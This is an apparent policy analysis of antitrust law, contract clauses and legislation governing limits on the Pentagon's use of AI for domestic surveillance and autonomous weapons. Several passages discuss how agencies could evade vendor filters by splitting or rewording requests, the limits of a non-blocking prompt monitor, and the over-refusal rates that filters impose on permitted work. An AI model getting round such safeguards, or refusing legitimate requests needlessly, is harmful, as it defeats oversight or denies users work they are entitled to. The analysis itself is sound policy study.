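Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named for two Supreme Court cases, competitors may jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that restrains trade. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not prohibit people from joining together to influence legislation, whatever their motive.

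*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same principle to lobbying executive officials. A union and several large coal companies had asked the secretary of labor to set a higher minimum wage for companies that sold coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. A small mine operator said the union and the large companies wanted to drive small mines out of business. The Court held that the lobbying was lawful even if this was its aim. A wage that every supplier must pay is a uniform condition of selling to the government, much like a standard contract clause.

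The doctrine does not protect a boycott meant to pressure the government. The railroads only asked for a law that would restrain trade, but the trial lawyers restrained trade themselves by jointly refusing work until they got the law they wanted. The Court said the lawyers had every right to publicize their cause and lobby officials, but not to stop work together. Four AI companies may therefore ask the Pentagon for a surveillance ban, but they lose the protection if they also agree to sign no contract until they get it.

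Courts disagree about whether Noerr-Pennington protects lobbying an official who is simply buying something. In *George R. Whitten, Jr., Inc. v. Paddock Pool Builders* (1970), a supplier of swimming pool equipment accused a competitor of persuading public bodies to write specifications that favored the competitor's product. The federal appeals court in Boston held that Noerr-Pennington did not cover efforts to sell to officials acting under competitive bidding laws. The court reasoned that such officials are choosing a product, and that a seller should not escape antitrust law just because its customer is public.

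Other appeals courts rejected this exception. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, did so in a 1982 case about rental car companies that had lobbied airports over the right to operate there. The Fifth Circuit did so in a 1985 dispute over electricity from federal dams. Judges who reject the exception worry that government business and government policy are too hard to separate. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

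Military AI is a good example of that difficulty, because when the Pentagon decides whether to accept a ban on surveillance, it is buying software and making policy in the same contract. *Whitten* probably poses little danger if the companies ask for a rule covering every supplier, especially through a public comment process like the one GSA held for its AI clause. The risk is greater if competitors meet together with a contracting officer to discuss the wording of one contract.

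### Why is a government clause safer than a pact?

In 1972, six years before the engineers' society lost its case, Congress passed the Brooks Act, which requires federal agencies to choose architects and engineers by their qualifications and negotiate the price afterwards. That is close to the rule the engineers could not lawfully adopt for themselves. Only the government, not its suppliers, may decide to forgo competition over some part of its purchase.

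A fixed AI clause would rely on the same freedom. The Pentagon would write the surveillance ban, and each vendor would sign it with the Pentagon instead of promising anything to a competitor. Nobody can use antitrust law against the federal government itself. In 2004 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed antitrust claims that a maker of mail sacks had brought against the Postal Service over its purchasing, because the Postal Service is part of the government. Felstead similarly argues that if a law required pauses in AI development, companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring.

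Some risk returns if the vendors write the clause together. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private association with their supporters, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code. State and local governments routinely turned that code into law, so the steel companies argued that this amounted to lobbying the government. The Supreme Court disagreed because the companies had packed a private vote among people with financial interests in the result.

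AI vendors could make the same mistake by adopting a model clause through an industry body and following it before any agency adopted it. The wording might also exclude a competitor. For example, a requirement that vendors run their own filters would shut out a startup whose model runs on the customer's computers, even if the startup accepted the ban on surveillance. A drafting group would be safer if an agency convened it, invited smaller companies and civil liberties groups, and made the final decision. The vendors should also avoid discussing prices or plans to bid.

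An agency can create legal risk by carrying promises between vendors. If an official asked four companies whether each would insist on the ban if the others did, and shared their answers with one another, a plaintiff could describe the official as the go-between for an agreement among them. OpenAI's request that the Pentagon offer every lab the same terms was safer, because OpenAI made it to the customer and left the other labs free to refuse.

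### Could the Defense Production Act protect an agreement?

Congress has already created one way for competitors to coordinate with government approval, in the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Section 708 of the act lets the president, or an official with delegated authority, arrange voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for the national defense. Companies that follow the terms of such an agreement have a defense against antitrust claims.

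The procedure requires officials to find a threat to the national defense or to programs that prepare for it. Government representatives must attend the companies' meetings. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the FTC, must also find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. An agreement lasts up to five years before it needs renewal.

The government has mostly used these agreements to get more supplies. Under one, shipping companies commit vessels that the military can call on in an emergency. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up another so that companies could coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

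A surveillance ban does not fit that purpose easily, because it leaves the military with fewer capabilities than it could otherwise have. A limit on unreliable autonomous weapons fits better, since commanders may want it too. Either way, the companies would need the administration's approval, and an administration that wanted the limit could write the clause itself. Section 708 would be more useful for keeping a limit working once it is in place, for example by letting vendors share evidence that someone had found a way around their filters.

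### Is the law about to change?

From 2000, Justice Department and FTC guidelines explained how the agencies judged collaborations between competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and now its chair, dissented, as Felstead recounts. In 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines, and work on a replacement was under way in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

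Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that several organizations, including RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, used the inquiry to ask for advice about AI safety, and that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by early August. The agencies do not appear to have published a draft since then.

New guidelines would help companies that want to share test results, but they would help a pact on surveillance much less, because they do not bind courts, private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Just Security calls this too slow for urgent security work because it often takes months, though contract terms can usually wait that long. A bigger difficulty is that the companies would be asking the Justice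 Department to approve a refusal to sell to another part of the same administration.

Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. Felstead points out that it excludes agreements that restrict output. The law could protect companies that jointly develop a way to detect surveillance requests, but it probably wouldn't protect them if they agreed to refuse those requests.

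The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would go further. One Democrat and one Republican from each chamber introduced the bill in July 2026, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), the American Institute of Physics's page on the Senate version, lists no action after the introduction on July 23. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

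The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect information-sharing about six kinds of AI risk. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, if their only real purpose was to reduce one of those risks. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith. Although the bill covers limits on use, its list of risks may be too narrow to allow the surveillance pact.

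| Risk in the bill | Mass surveillance of Americans by the Pentagon | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, copying or hostile use by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran | No | No, if the US military is the user |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons | No | Only if the weapon is one of these |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No | Only if a malfunction could cause it |
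| Loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down AI | No | Arguable |
| AI improving itself in a way that creates a risk above | No | Very unlikely |
| Vulnerability to unauthorized access | Very unlikely | Only if an intruder could take over the weapon |

The companies' best argument on autonomous weapons is the loss-of-control risk. A commander would be less able to control or disable a weapon that nobody could recall after launch. But the commander would have chosen to use such a weapon, while the bill's examples involve AI that acts deceptively or without authorization. A court could read the bill either way, and the companies would have the burden of proof.

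A company might cite the unauthorized-access risk to justify an agreement limiting surveillance, because the bill's definition of that risk includes unauthorized "use". An agency that violated its license by monitoring Americans would arguably be using the model without authorization. But the use must also create one of the other listed risks or benefit a hostile country, and domestic surveillance by an American agency would rarely do either.

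Four companies could plausibly notify the Justice Department that they would not supply AI for the Pentagon's offensive cyber weapons, since the bill doesn't say whose weapons count, but oddly, they could not do the same for surveillance of Americans. The bill bars "boycotting" only in its part on sharing information, so the part on agreements to limit AI might cover a joint refusal to sell. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, and it could easily make that case against an agreement that weakened American cyber operations.

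### Should Congress let companies agree on restrictions?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most antitrust experts on a November 2026 panel opposed a special exemption for AI safety, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought that enforcers had no expertise in weighing lost competition against other social benefits, and that the engineers' case arguably forbade them from doing so. If safety could excuse a restraint, other industries would soon ask for the same treatment for their own causes.

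FTC chair Ferguson is also wary, and said in September 2026 that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because both could protect them from new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that this was his personal opinion. The Trump administration later called the AI companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That request concerned a coordinated slowdown, so neither comment was about limits on government use. A surveillance ban would also do less to keep out new competitors, because a startup can accept it as easily as a large company can.

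Supporters of the July bill answer that AI companies share less security information than they lawfully could. Just Security reports that the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter Chinese labs' copying of their models. Two people who helped develop the proposal behind the bill wrote the article. The bill's notice requirement and burden of proof do make abuse harder. But these arguments are about fast-moving threats on which the companies and the government mostly agree, and they may disagree about use restrictions.

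An exemption broad enough to cover use restrictions could also work against the public. If vendors are allowed to jointly refuse to sell without a surveillance ban, they might also ask to jointly refuse duties they dislike, such as GSA's rule that they report material violations within 72 hours. Congress could limit the exemption to restrictions that protect civil liberties, but it would then have to define those restrictions, and it could put the same definition into a mandatory clause.

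The exemption would matter most when the government refused to adopt a limit. People at risk of surveillance would then have the most to gain from a pact among vendors. The Pentagon's complaint about a corporate veto would also be strongest then, because the military can buy elsewhere when one company refuses but not when every capable supplier does.

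## Could anyone enforce a limit on the government's own use?

A limit protects people only if someone can find out that an agency has broken it and then do something about it. Suppose a standard clause forbids the Pentagon from using AI for surveillance of Americans. An office in the department buys location data on 10,000 Americans from a broker and uses a model on a classified network to profile each person's habits and contacts.

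### Who would notice?

The vendor knows the model best, but what it can see depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | What the vendor can see | How the vendor can block a use |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud servers with the vendor's own filters | Requests and answers, if the contract lets it look | With a filter, or by cutting off access |
| A classified cloud outside the vendor's control | Little or nothing, unless its cleared staff have access | Only with refusals trained into the model |
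| The agency's own computers, with a downloaded model | Nothing | Only with trained refusals, which the agency may be able to remove |
| Inside an integrator's product | Whatever the integrator passes on | With trained refusals, or with the integrator's help |

Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no visibility into the models it supplied to the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon's version of Claude has a monitor that records a risk score for prompts. But Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything, according to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. So the monitor might score thousands of the office's prompts as suspicious, and Anthropic would never see those scores.

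OpenAI says its cloud deployment lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. But a filter would struggle to detect domestic surveillance. Each prompt concerns one person, and a request to summarize someone's movements looks much the same for a foreign suspect as for a shopper in Ohio. Someone would have to look at many prompts together and know who the people were to recognize the surveillance.

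OpenAI's cleared employees could enforce a limit if the Pentagon let them into the relevant program. A security clearance does not entitle its holder to see every secret at that level. An employee who saw something troubling also could not freely describe it to uncleared managers. By November 2026 a former Pentagon official was leading the company's work on military limits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her experience should help OpenAI recognize a suspicious program, but it does not give the company access to one.

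Logs would be the best evidence of a breach, but the government tends to want control of them. In its clause for civilian purchasing, GSA claimed ownership of all data outputs and runtime logs, according to IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026). An earlier draft of the clause also required "eyes off" handling of government data, according to the legal blog BuildSmart (2026). These rules keep companies from exploiting sensitive records, but they also leave the evidence of a breach with the agency that committed it.

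Even asking about a use can hurt a vendor. The Pentagon held it against Anthropic that an executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although the court record does not show whether the worry was moral, legal or technical. Judge Lin wrote in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that a government lawyer had cited such "questioning" as a sign of subversion. She called the idea that disagreement makes a company a potential saboteur "Orwellian". Even after that ruling, a vendor may prefer not to ask. A standard clause could help by giving vendors an express right to ask about a suspected breach and naming an official who must answer.

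The Pentagon's inspector general can demand the department's records and so has much better access than any vendor. But the defense secretary can stop an investigation that involves intelligence or sensitive operational plans if the secretary considers this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress. The president can also remove inspectors general, and President Trump removed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others in January 2025. Inspectors general can publish findings and refer crimes to prosecutors, but they cannot order an office to stop what it is doing.

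Congressional committees can call witnesses, demand documents and cut off money. But they first need a reason to look, which would probably have to come from an inspector general or a whistleblower. An article in Lawfare notes that Congress has imposed limited reporting requirements on military AI. A duty to report every use of AI on Americans' personal data would be more useful than a general report on the technology.

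The 10,000 people profiled are unlikely to find out, and any who suspected it would have trouble suing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who sued could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications.

### Would the profiling break the clause?

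Suppose an inspector general finds the profiles. Buying and analyzing such data is probably lawful, so whether the office has broken its promise depends on the wording of the clause. The table applies three invented wordings to the same conduct.

| Wording | Is the profiling a breach? | How the government could loosen the limit |
|---|---|---|
| "The agency will not use the system to monitor Americans, even where the law allows it." | Yes | By getting the vendor to sign a change |
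| "The agency will not use the system for unlawful surveillance." | Only if the profiling is illegal | By changing the law, or its lawyers' reading of it |
| "The agency will follow its own policy on surveillance." | Only if the policy forbids it | By rewriting the policy |

A flat prohibition is the easiest limit to enforce, because the vendor has to prove only what the office did. Its terms still need definitions, though. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that the words "illegal surveillance of Americans" only seem simple. Drafters could avoid some disputes over definitions by setting a numerical limit, such as forbidding an office to profile more than 20 Americans a year without a court order. Such a limit is crude, but an auditor can check it by counting the people profiled.

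A ban on unlawful use is weaker. It forbids nothing new, but it does give the vendor a legal claim if the ban is broken. In Washington Technology, Tillipman separates the scope of a restriction from its enforceability. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of other people's constitutional rights, but it could sue if the government broke a promise in its contract with the company. The profiling in this case is probably legal, so the ban probably gives OpenAI no claim over it.

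A contract term that relies on agency policy is weakest when the agency can change that policy. OpenAI's weapons term has this weakness unless the contract actually freezes today's policies. Tillipman says that depends on wording OpenAI has not published. Even freezing the policies may not help much, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

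The first version of OpenAI's surveillance terms banned "unconstrained monitoring", so an office that required a supervisor's signature for each profile could have called its monitoring constrained. The March additions leave less room for that argument because they explicitly mention deliberate tracking with purchased data, which describes the office's conduct almost exactly.

Suppose instead that the office asks the model to map the contacts of 50 foreign suspects, and the results include profiles of 10,000 Americans. The office can say that it never intended to monitor them. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" may defeat the prohibition in such cases. She proposes defining surveillance to include foreseeable side effects, or setting a procedure for handling them. The procedure might require the office to delete the 10,000 profiles and notify an auditor.

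### What could the vendor get from a court?

Suppose the clause is a flat prohibition and the vendor has learned of the breach. Most federal contracts come under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, which requires the vendor to start by sending a written claim to the contracting officer, who works for the agency the vendor is accusing. If the officer rejects the claim, the vendor can appeal to a board of contract appeals or to the Court of Federal Claims. The vendor can ask for money or for a ruling on what the contract means. A company that supplied its model through an integrator usually cannot file its own claim and needs the integrator to bring one for it.

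Meanwhile, the vendor typically has to keep performing, as Tillipman explains, so the office could finish its profiles with the vendor's help. A serious breach by the government can sometimes release a contractor from this duty, but a vendor that wrongly stops work is itself in breach and may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement.

Money is also a poor remedy here. Damages compensate a company for what it lost, and the agency has paid this vendor in full. The Navy once copied a 3D graphics program made by Bitmanagement, a German company, onto hundreds of thousands of computers without using the tracking tool that the license required. Bitmanagement won on appeal in 2021, but the trial court then awarded it only $154,400, based largely on how many people had used the program. An AI vendor might get even less for a use that harmed other people and cost the vendor nothing. The clause could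 set a fixed payment for each violation, though a court may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment.

The vendor would rather have an injunction ordering the government to stop. The Court of Federal Claims ordinarily awards money in contract cases, and other federal courts generally won't order the government to keep a contractual promise. Those other courts can issue an injunction when the claim rests on something other than the contract. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), the D.C. Circuit let a maker of navigation equipment seek an order against the Coast Guard's release of its technical data, because its claim rested on property rights and a trade secrets law. Anthropic's March 2026 injunction rested on the Constitution and federal statutes, not on a breach of contract. A vendor would have a better chance of getting an injunction to enforce a surveillance ban if Congress had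 also written the ban into law.

Secrecy could end the surveillance case before a court ruled on the merits. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had canceled a contract for a stealth aircraft, and the builders said the government had withheld information they needed. The Supreme Court held that judges could not decide this claim without exposing military secrets, so it left both sides where they stood before the lawsuit. The same result in the surveillance case would let the office keep its profiles.

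These rules may not apply to the Pentagon's largest AI deals. Other transaction agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, so the parties have only the dispute procedures and remedies they negotiated. Drafters could therefore provide for a quick decision by an arbitrator with a security clearance, or let the vendor suspend service to the offending office while the dispute continues.

The government also has a defense that private customers lack. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, it does not owe damages when a public and general act of government prevents it from keeping a contract. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a dealer bought silk from the Army, and the federal railroad administration then stopped freight shipments of silk. The price fell before the silk arrived, but the Supreme Court denied the dealer compensation because the embargo applied to everyone.

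The defense has limits. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favorable accounting rules to companies that took over failing savings banks. Congress later abolished those rules, and the government had to pay damages. Under the main opinion's reasoning, the government cannot use the defense when a large part of a new law's effect is to release the government from its own contracts.

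A general emergency law on searching commercial data might therefore excuse the surveillance office. Under a law that canceled use restrictions in AI contracts, the surveillance could go ahead, but the government would probably still owe damages. An internal order telling contracting officers to ignore the clause would be an even weaker excuse.

### Is walking away the only real sanction?

When OpenAI published its Pentagon terms, it wrote that if the government violated them, "as with any contract, we could terminate it", though it did not expect this to happen. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Duffy replies that this freedom to leave is the only mechanism that can force the government to comply. Anthropic had also assumed it could leave, and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier,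 but Hegseth instead designated the company a supply chain risk.

Termination is a blunt tool even without retaliation. It withdraws the model from every user, including those who have done nothing wrong, and it comes after the forbidden use. It may not be possible when the military depends on the product. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) cites sources who said in February 2026 that replacing Claude with an equally powerful tool on the Pentagon's classified networks might take three months or longer. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement, which could weaken any leverage a vendor gains from that dependence.

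OpenAI replies that its filters, cloud-only deployment and cleared staff make its red lines more enforceable than those in Anthropic's original contract. Duffy accepts that these structural limits are "not insignificant". They give OpenAI a chance to block a use before it happens, which Anthropic lacked.

But if the Pentagon demanded a looser filter, OpenAI could keep its safeguards only by refusing and risking the contract, so Duffy's objection still applies. Sam Altman seemed to recognize this in March 2026 when he told staff he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". While the government cooperates, technical control makes OpenAI less dependent on terminating the contract, but it helps much less once the two sides openly disagree.

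### Would a model that refuses work better?

A refusal requires no lawsuit, but it judges individual requests, while a contract can forbid a purpose.

| | Contractual ban | Filter or trained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| When it works | After someone detects and proves a breach | When the user makes the request |
| Surveillance split into harmless-looking requests | Covered, if the wording covers the purpose | Often missed |
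| Permitted work that looks suspicious | Allowed | Sometimes blocked |
| Emergency | The user can act first and argue later | The user needs an override or another model |
| How a determined agency evades it | By reading it narrowly or hiding the breach | By rewording requests or switching models |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behavior in all contexts. Attempts to bypass them succeed less often than they used to, but still fairly often. The report suggests that developers may need several layers of protection. A contractual ban can be one of them, because it still prohibits uses that the technical safeguards fail to block.

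A military buyer will also care about permitted requests that a filter blocks by mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency sends a model a million requests a day, 100 of which break the clause. A filter that catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of the rest would stop 90 violations and about 1,000 permitted requests. Most of the users wrongly blocked could probably rephrase and try again, but one of them might be an officer with only minutes to act. Real filters may do better or worse, but when violations are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be legitimate.

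This gives a commander a good reason to prefer a contractual ban, which cannot stop a system in the middle of an operation. Yet the Pentagon fought Anthropic over contract terms and accepted OpenAI's filters. Tillipman attributes this to OpenAI's contract, which let the government interpret the limits and so looked less like a constraint. A contractual ban lets a supplier accuse the military publicly, and perhaps in court, of breaking its word. A filter gives the supplier no basis for that accusation, and the Pentagon can test it before deployment and press for changes. The Pentagon has still cared about filters, as its interest in "minimal refusal rates" showed.

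Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue from the buyer's side against vendor control of military AI. A supplier can build its policies into a model, change them with an update, or threaten to withdraw the product. They propose that the state own the software layer that sets limits, keeps logs and approves actions, and treat the commercial models behind it as replaceable. The proposal is conceptual, and they do not test it.

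Their design would answer the complaint about a corporate veto, and one filter could apply the same limit to every vendor's model. But an agency that owns the filter can switch it off. If the surveillance office controlled both the filter and the logs, it would be enforcing the clause against itself. A safer version would give control to a different office and send a copy of the logs to the inspector general.

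### Is a common clause easier to enforce than separate ones?

When each vendor has its own contract, a ruling on one may not settle disputes over another. If a court decided what "monitor" meant in OpenAI's contract, Google's contract might use another word. With a standard clause, one ruling would guide every later dispute, and vendors could share the legal costs. An unfavorable ruling would also affect every vendor, but the agency could fix the wording for all of them in one revision.

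A common auditor would help more. If an office spread its 10,000 profiles over four vendors' models, each company would see only a quarter of them, but an auditor with access to all four sets of logs could see them all. Such audits would require skilled government staff, whose numbers are falling. *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are depleting the Pentagon's purchasing workforce just as those officials are expected to exercise more judgment under its AI strategy. A requirement for outside checks also does little if the government postpones them, as it did with cybersecurity certification.

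The common clause would also make it harder to replace a vendor that objected. If OpenAI withdrew over the surveillance, Google could not lawfully take over the forbidden work, but it could still take the rest of OpenAI's business. OpenAI would therefore have a reason to keep quiet. The clause could remove that reason by suspending the offending office's access to every vendor's model once an auditor confirmed a breach. The office would then gain nothing by switching suppliers, and the company that reported the breach would lose no more than its rivals.

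The danger of a standard clause is that any loophole in it would appear in every contract. Disputes usually clarify vague terms over time, but Tillipman argues that this is too slow for AI contracts because vendors have to apply the terms continuously. If a common clause had copied OpenAI's first wording, every contract would have used "unconstrained monitoring" as the limit. With separate contracts, at least one company might hold out for something stronger, as Anthropic did for about two years.

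A common clause is therefore easier to enforce than separate contracts only if it forbids the use outright, defines its terms and gives someone outside the agency access to the logs. Otherwise, separate contracts may do slightly better, because a strong limit in one of them at least keeps that company's model out of the forbidden work. The Lawfare article argues that only legislation would survive a change of supplier or president. A common clause would also survive a change of supplier, but without a statute it might not survive a change of president.

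## Would government buyers accept the same restrictions from every vendor?

A standard clause limiting how governments use AI would need the consent of the government it restrains. The Pentagon has fought limits written by suppliers, but it has operated under its own limit on autonomous weapons since 2012. Some members of Congress want to turn that limit into law and add a ban on domestic surveillance. In 2026, the White House collected promises from AI companies while loosening rules for its own agencies.

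### What would the Pentagon object to?

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected mainly to having a supplier judge its operations. If officials wrote the clause themselves, they would mostly resolve that objection, but two others would remain.

Nobody can foresee every mission. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that new technology can make a policy on AI outdated within six months. Suppose a clause requires a person to approve each shot, and an enemy sends 200 drones at a base at once. The operators could not approve shots fast enough to save the base. Drafters can foresee this case and write an exception for it, but cases they can't foresee require a way to waive the limit.

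According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), Congress already requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days when it waives its review of an autonomous weapon. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. A contract clause could require the same notice to vendors.

The other objection is that adversaries may accept no such limits. Rounds wants any policy to take account of what they are doing, and Hegseth wrote in his January memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If an enemy's weapon picks a target in one second, an American weapon that waits ten seconds for a person may lose. The argument is much weaker for other uses. A ban on profiling Americans would not slow down American weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should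 keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Pentagon also has reasons to want a common limit. In early tests, its Maven targeting system correctly identified tanks only 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The system has probably improved since then, but a commander would still want people to check a tool with that record. A common clause would also spare the Pentagon from negotiating permitted uses with each supplier and let officials move a task from one company's model to another's without changing the rules.

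Perhaps most important to the Pentagon, its own lawyers would have written the limit and would be the first to interpret it. Commanders would accept the limit more easily for that reason, though everyone else would find it harder to trust.

### What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" mean?

The Department of Defense's existing limit on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it last revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

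Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, takes the phrase to require broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person doesn't have to approve each shot, so a commander could study an area, conclude that the only vehicles there are enemy tanks, and launch a weapon that finds and destroys them by itself.

A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". If the official meant that a person approves each target, that contradicts the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. An AI company that relied on the official's description would think it had a stronger promise than the directive contains.

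The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and another under secretary must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before the military fields it. Some systems are exempt from this review, including weapons that defend a crewed base or ship against incoming missiles or drones while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need". The waiver covers only the review, so the general rule on human judgment still applies.

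The directive has a large gap as a limit on AI companies' products because it does not apply to cyber tools or to systems that are not weapons. A language model that ranks targets for an analyst is probably not a weapon system, even if the analyst nearly always follows its ranking.

The war with Iran showed how much this gap could matter. In a sworn declaration quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped the military strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. Several teams working in parallel would have had longer for each target, but people approving strikes at that pace may add little judgment of their own.

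The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

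The update could tighten the directive as well as loosen it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for sharper definitions, because people routinely confuse terms like "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was not especially worried, since he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons.

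If the new version of the rule is looser, vendors whose contracts preserve the 2023 text, as OpenAI's may, could face stricter limits than other vendors. A standard clause could avoid this by copying the text of the rule into every vendor's contract.

### What has Congress drafted?

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill through which Congress sets defense policy. The draft contains the most detailed limits on military AI that a congressional committee has approved. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of this language to a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

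The draft would require commanders and operators to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It is more specific about what this means than the directive is about "appropriate levels of human judgment". People must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and end its use of force. The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control and must record the data and logic it used to select targets. Those records would help an investigator reconstruct a strike, though the draft doesn't give vendors a right to see them.

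The Pentagon would also have to sort systems by risk. The Coons–Reed bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026), has one level for systems whose failure would pose little or no risk to human life and another for those whose failure would pose a moderate or high risk. The required human judgment depends on the level. The committee's version covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, so it would close part of the gap that Grok's use in Maven exposed.

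The Pentagon could never use AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to carry out certain surveillance inside the United States, or to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment." That phrase comes from the directive and is vague, so a supplier and a commander could still disagree about whether a strike broke the ban.

Several senators had introduced bills of their own. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act contains the same three bans and little else. Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and Mark Kelly worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam on the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The table draws mainly on Just Security's comparison.

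| Text | Main approach | Records | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee draft | Three bans, plus rules on supervision, testing and training | Target-selection data and logic; a repository of failures | None for the three bans |
| Slotkin | The same three bans | Not a focus of the bill | The defense secretary may waive the weapons ban |
| Schiff | A named commander answers for each attack or class of attacks | A repository of incidents and failures | Not a focus of the bill |
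| Kelly–Subramanyam | Design, testing and training that help people understand the weapon | Records of targeting decisions | Not a focus of the bill |

Under Slotkin's waiver, the secretary may allow lethal force without the usual human judgment in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the system errs no more often than trained people doing similar work. Maven's early version would have failed that test badly.

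An AI system could meet a limit on error rates and still do more harm than people would, because it works faster. Suppose people wrongly identify 16% of targets and the system only 10%. If people can process 100 targets a day and the system 1,000, the number of daily mistakes rises from 16 to 100. The first day of the war with Iran reportedly involved more than 1,000 targets, ten times what the military could process in a day before Maven. A limit on error rates therefore needs to be combined with a limit on pace, or at least a minimum time for review, but none of the bills deals with pace.

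### How strong is the surveillance ban?

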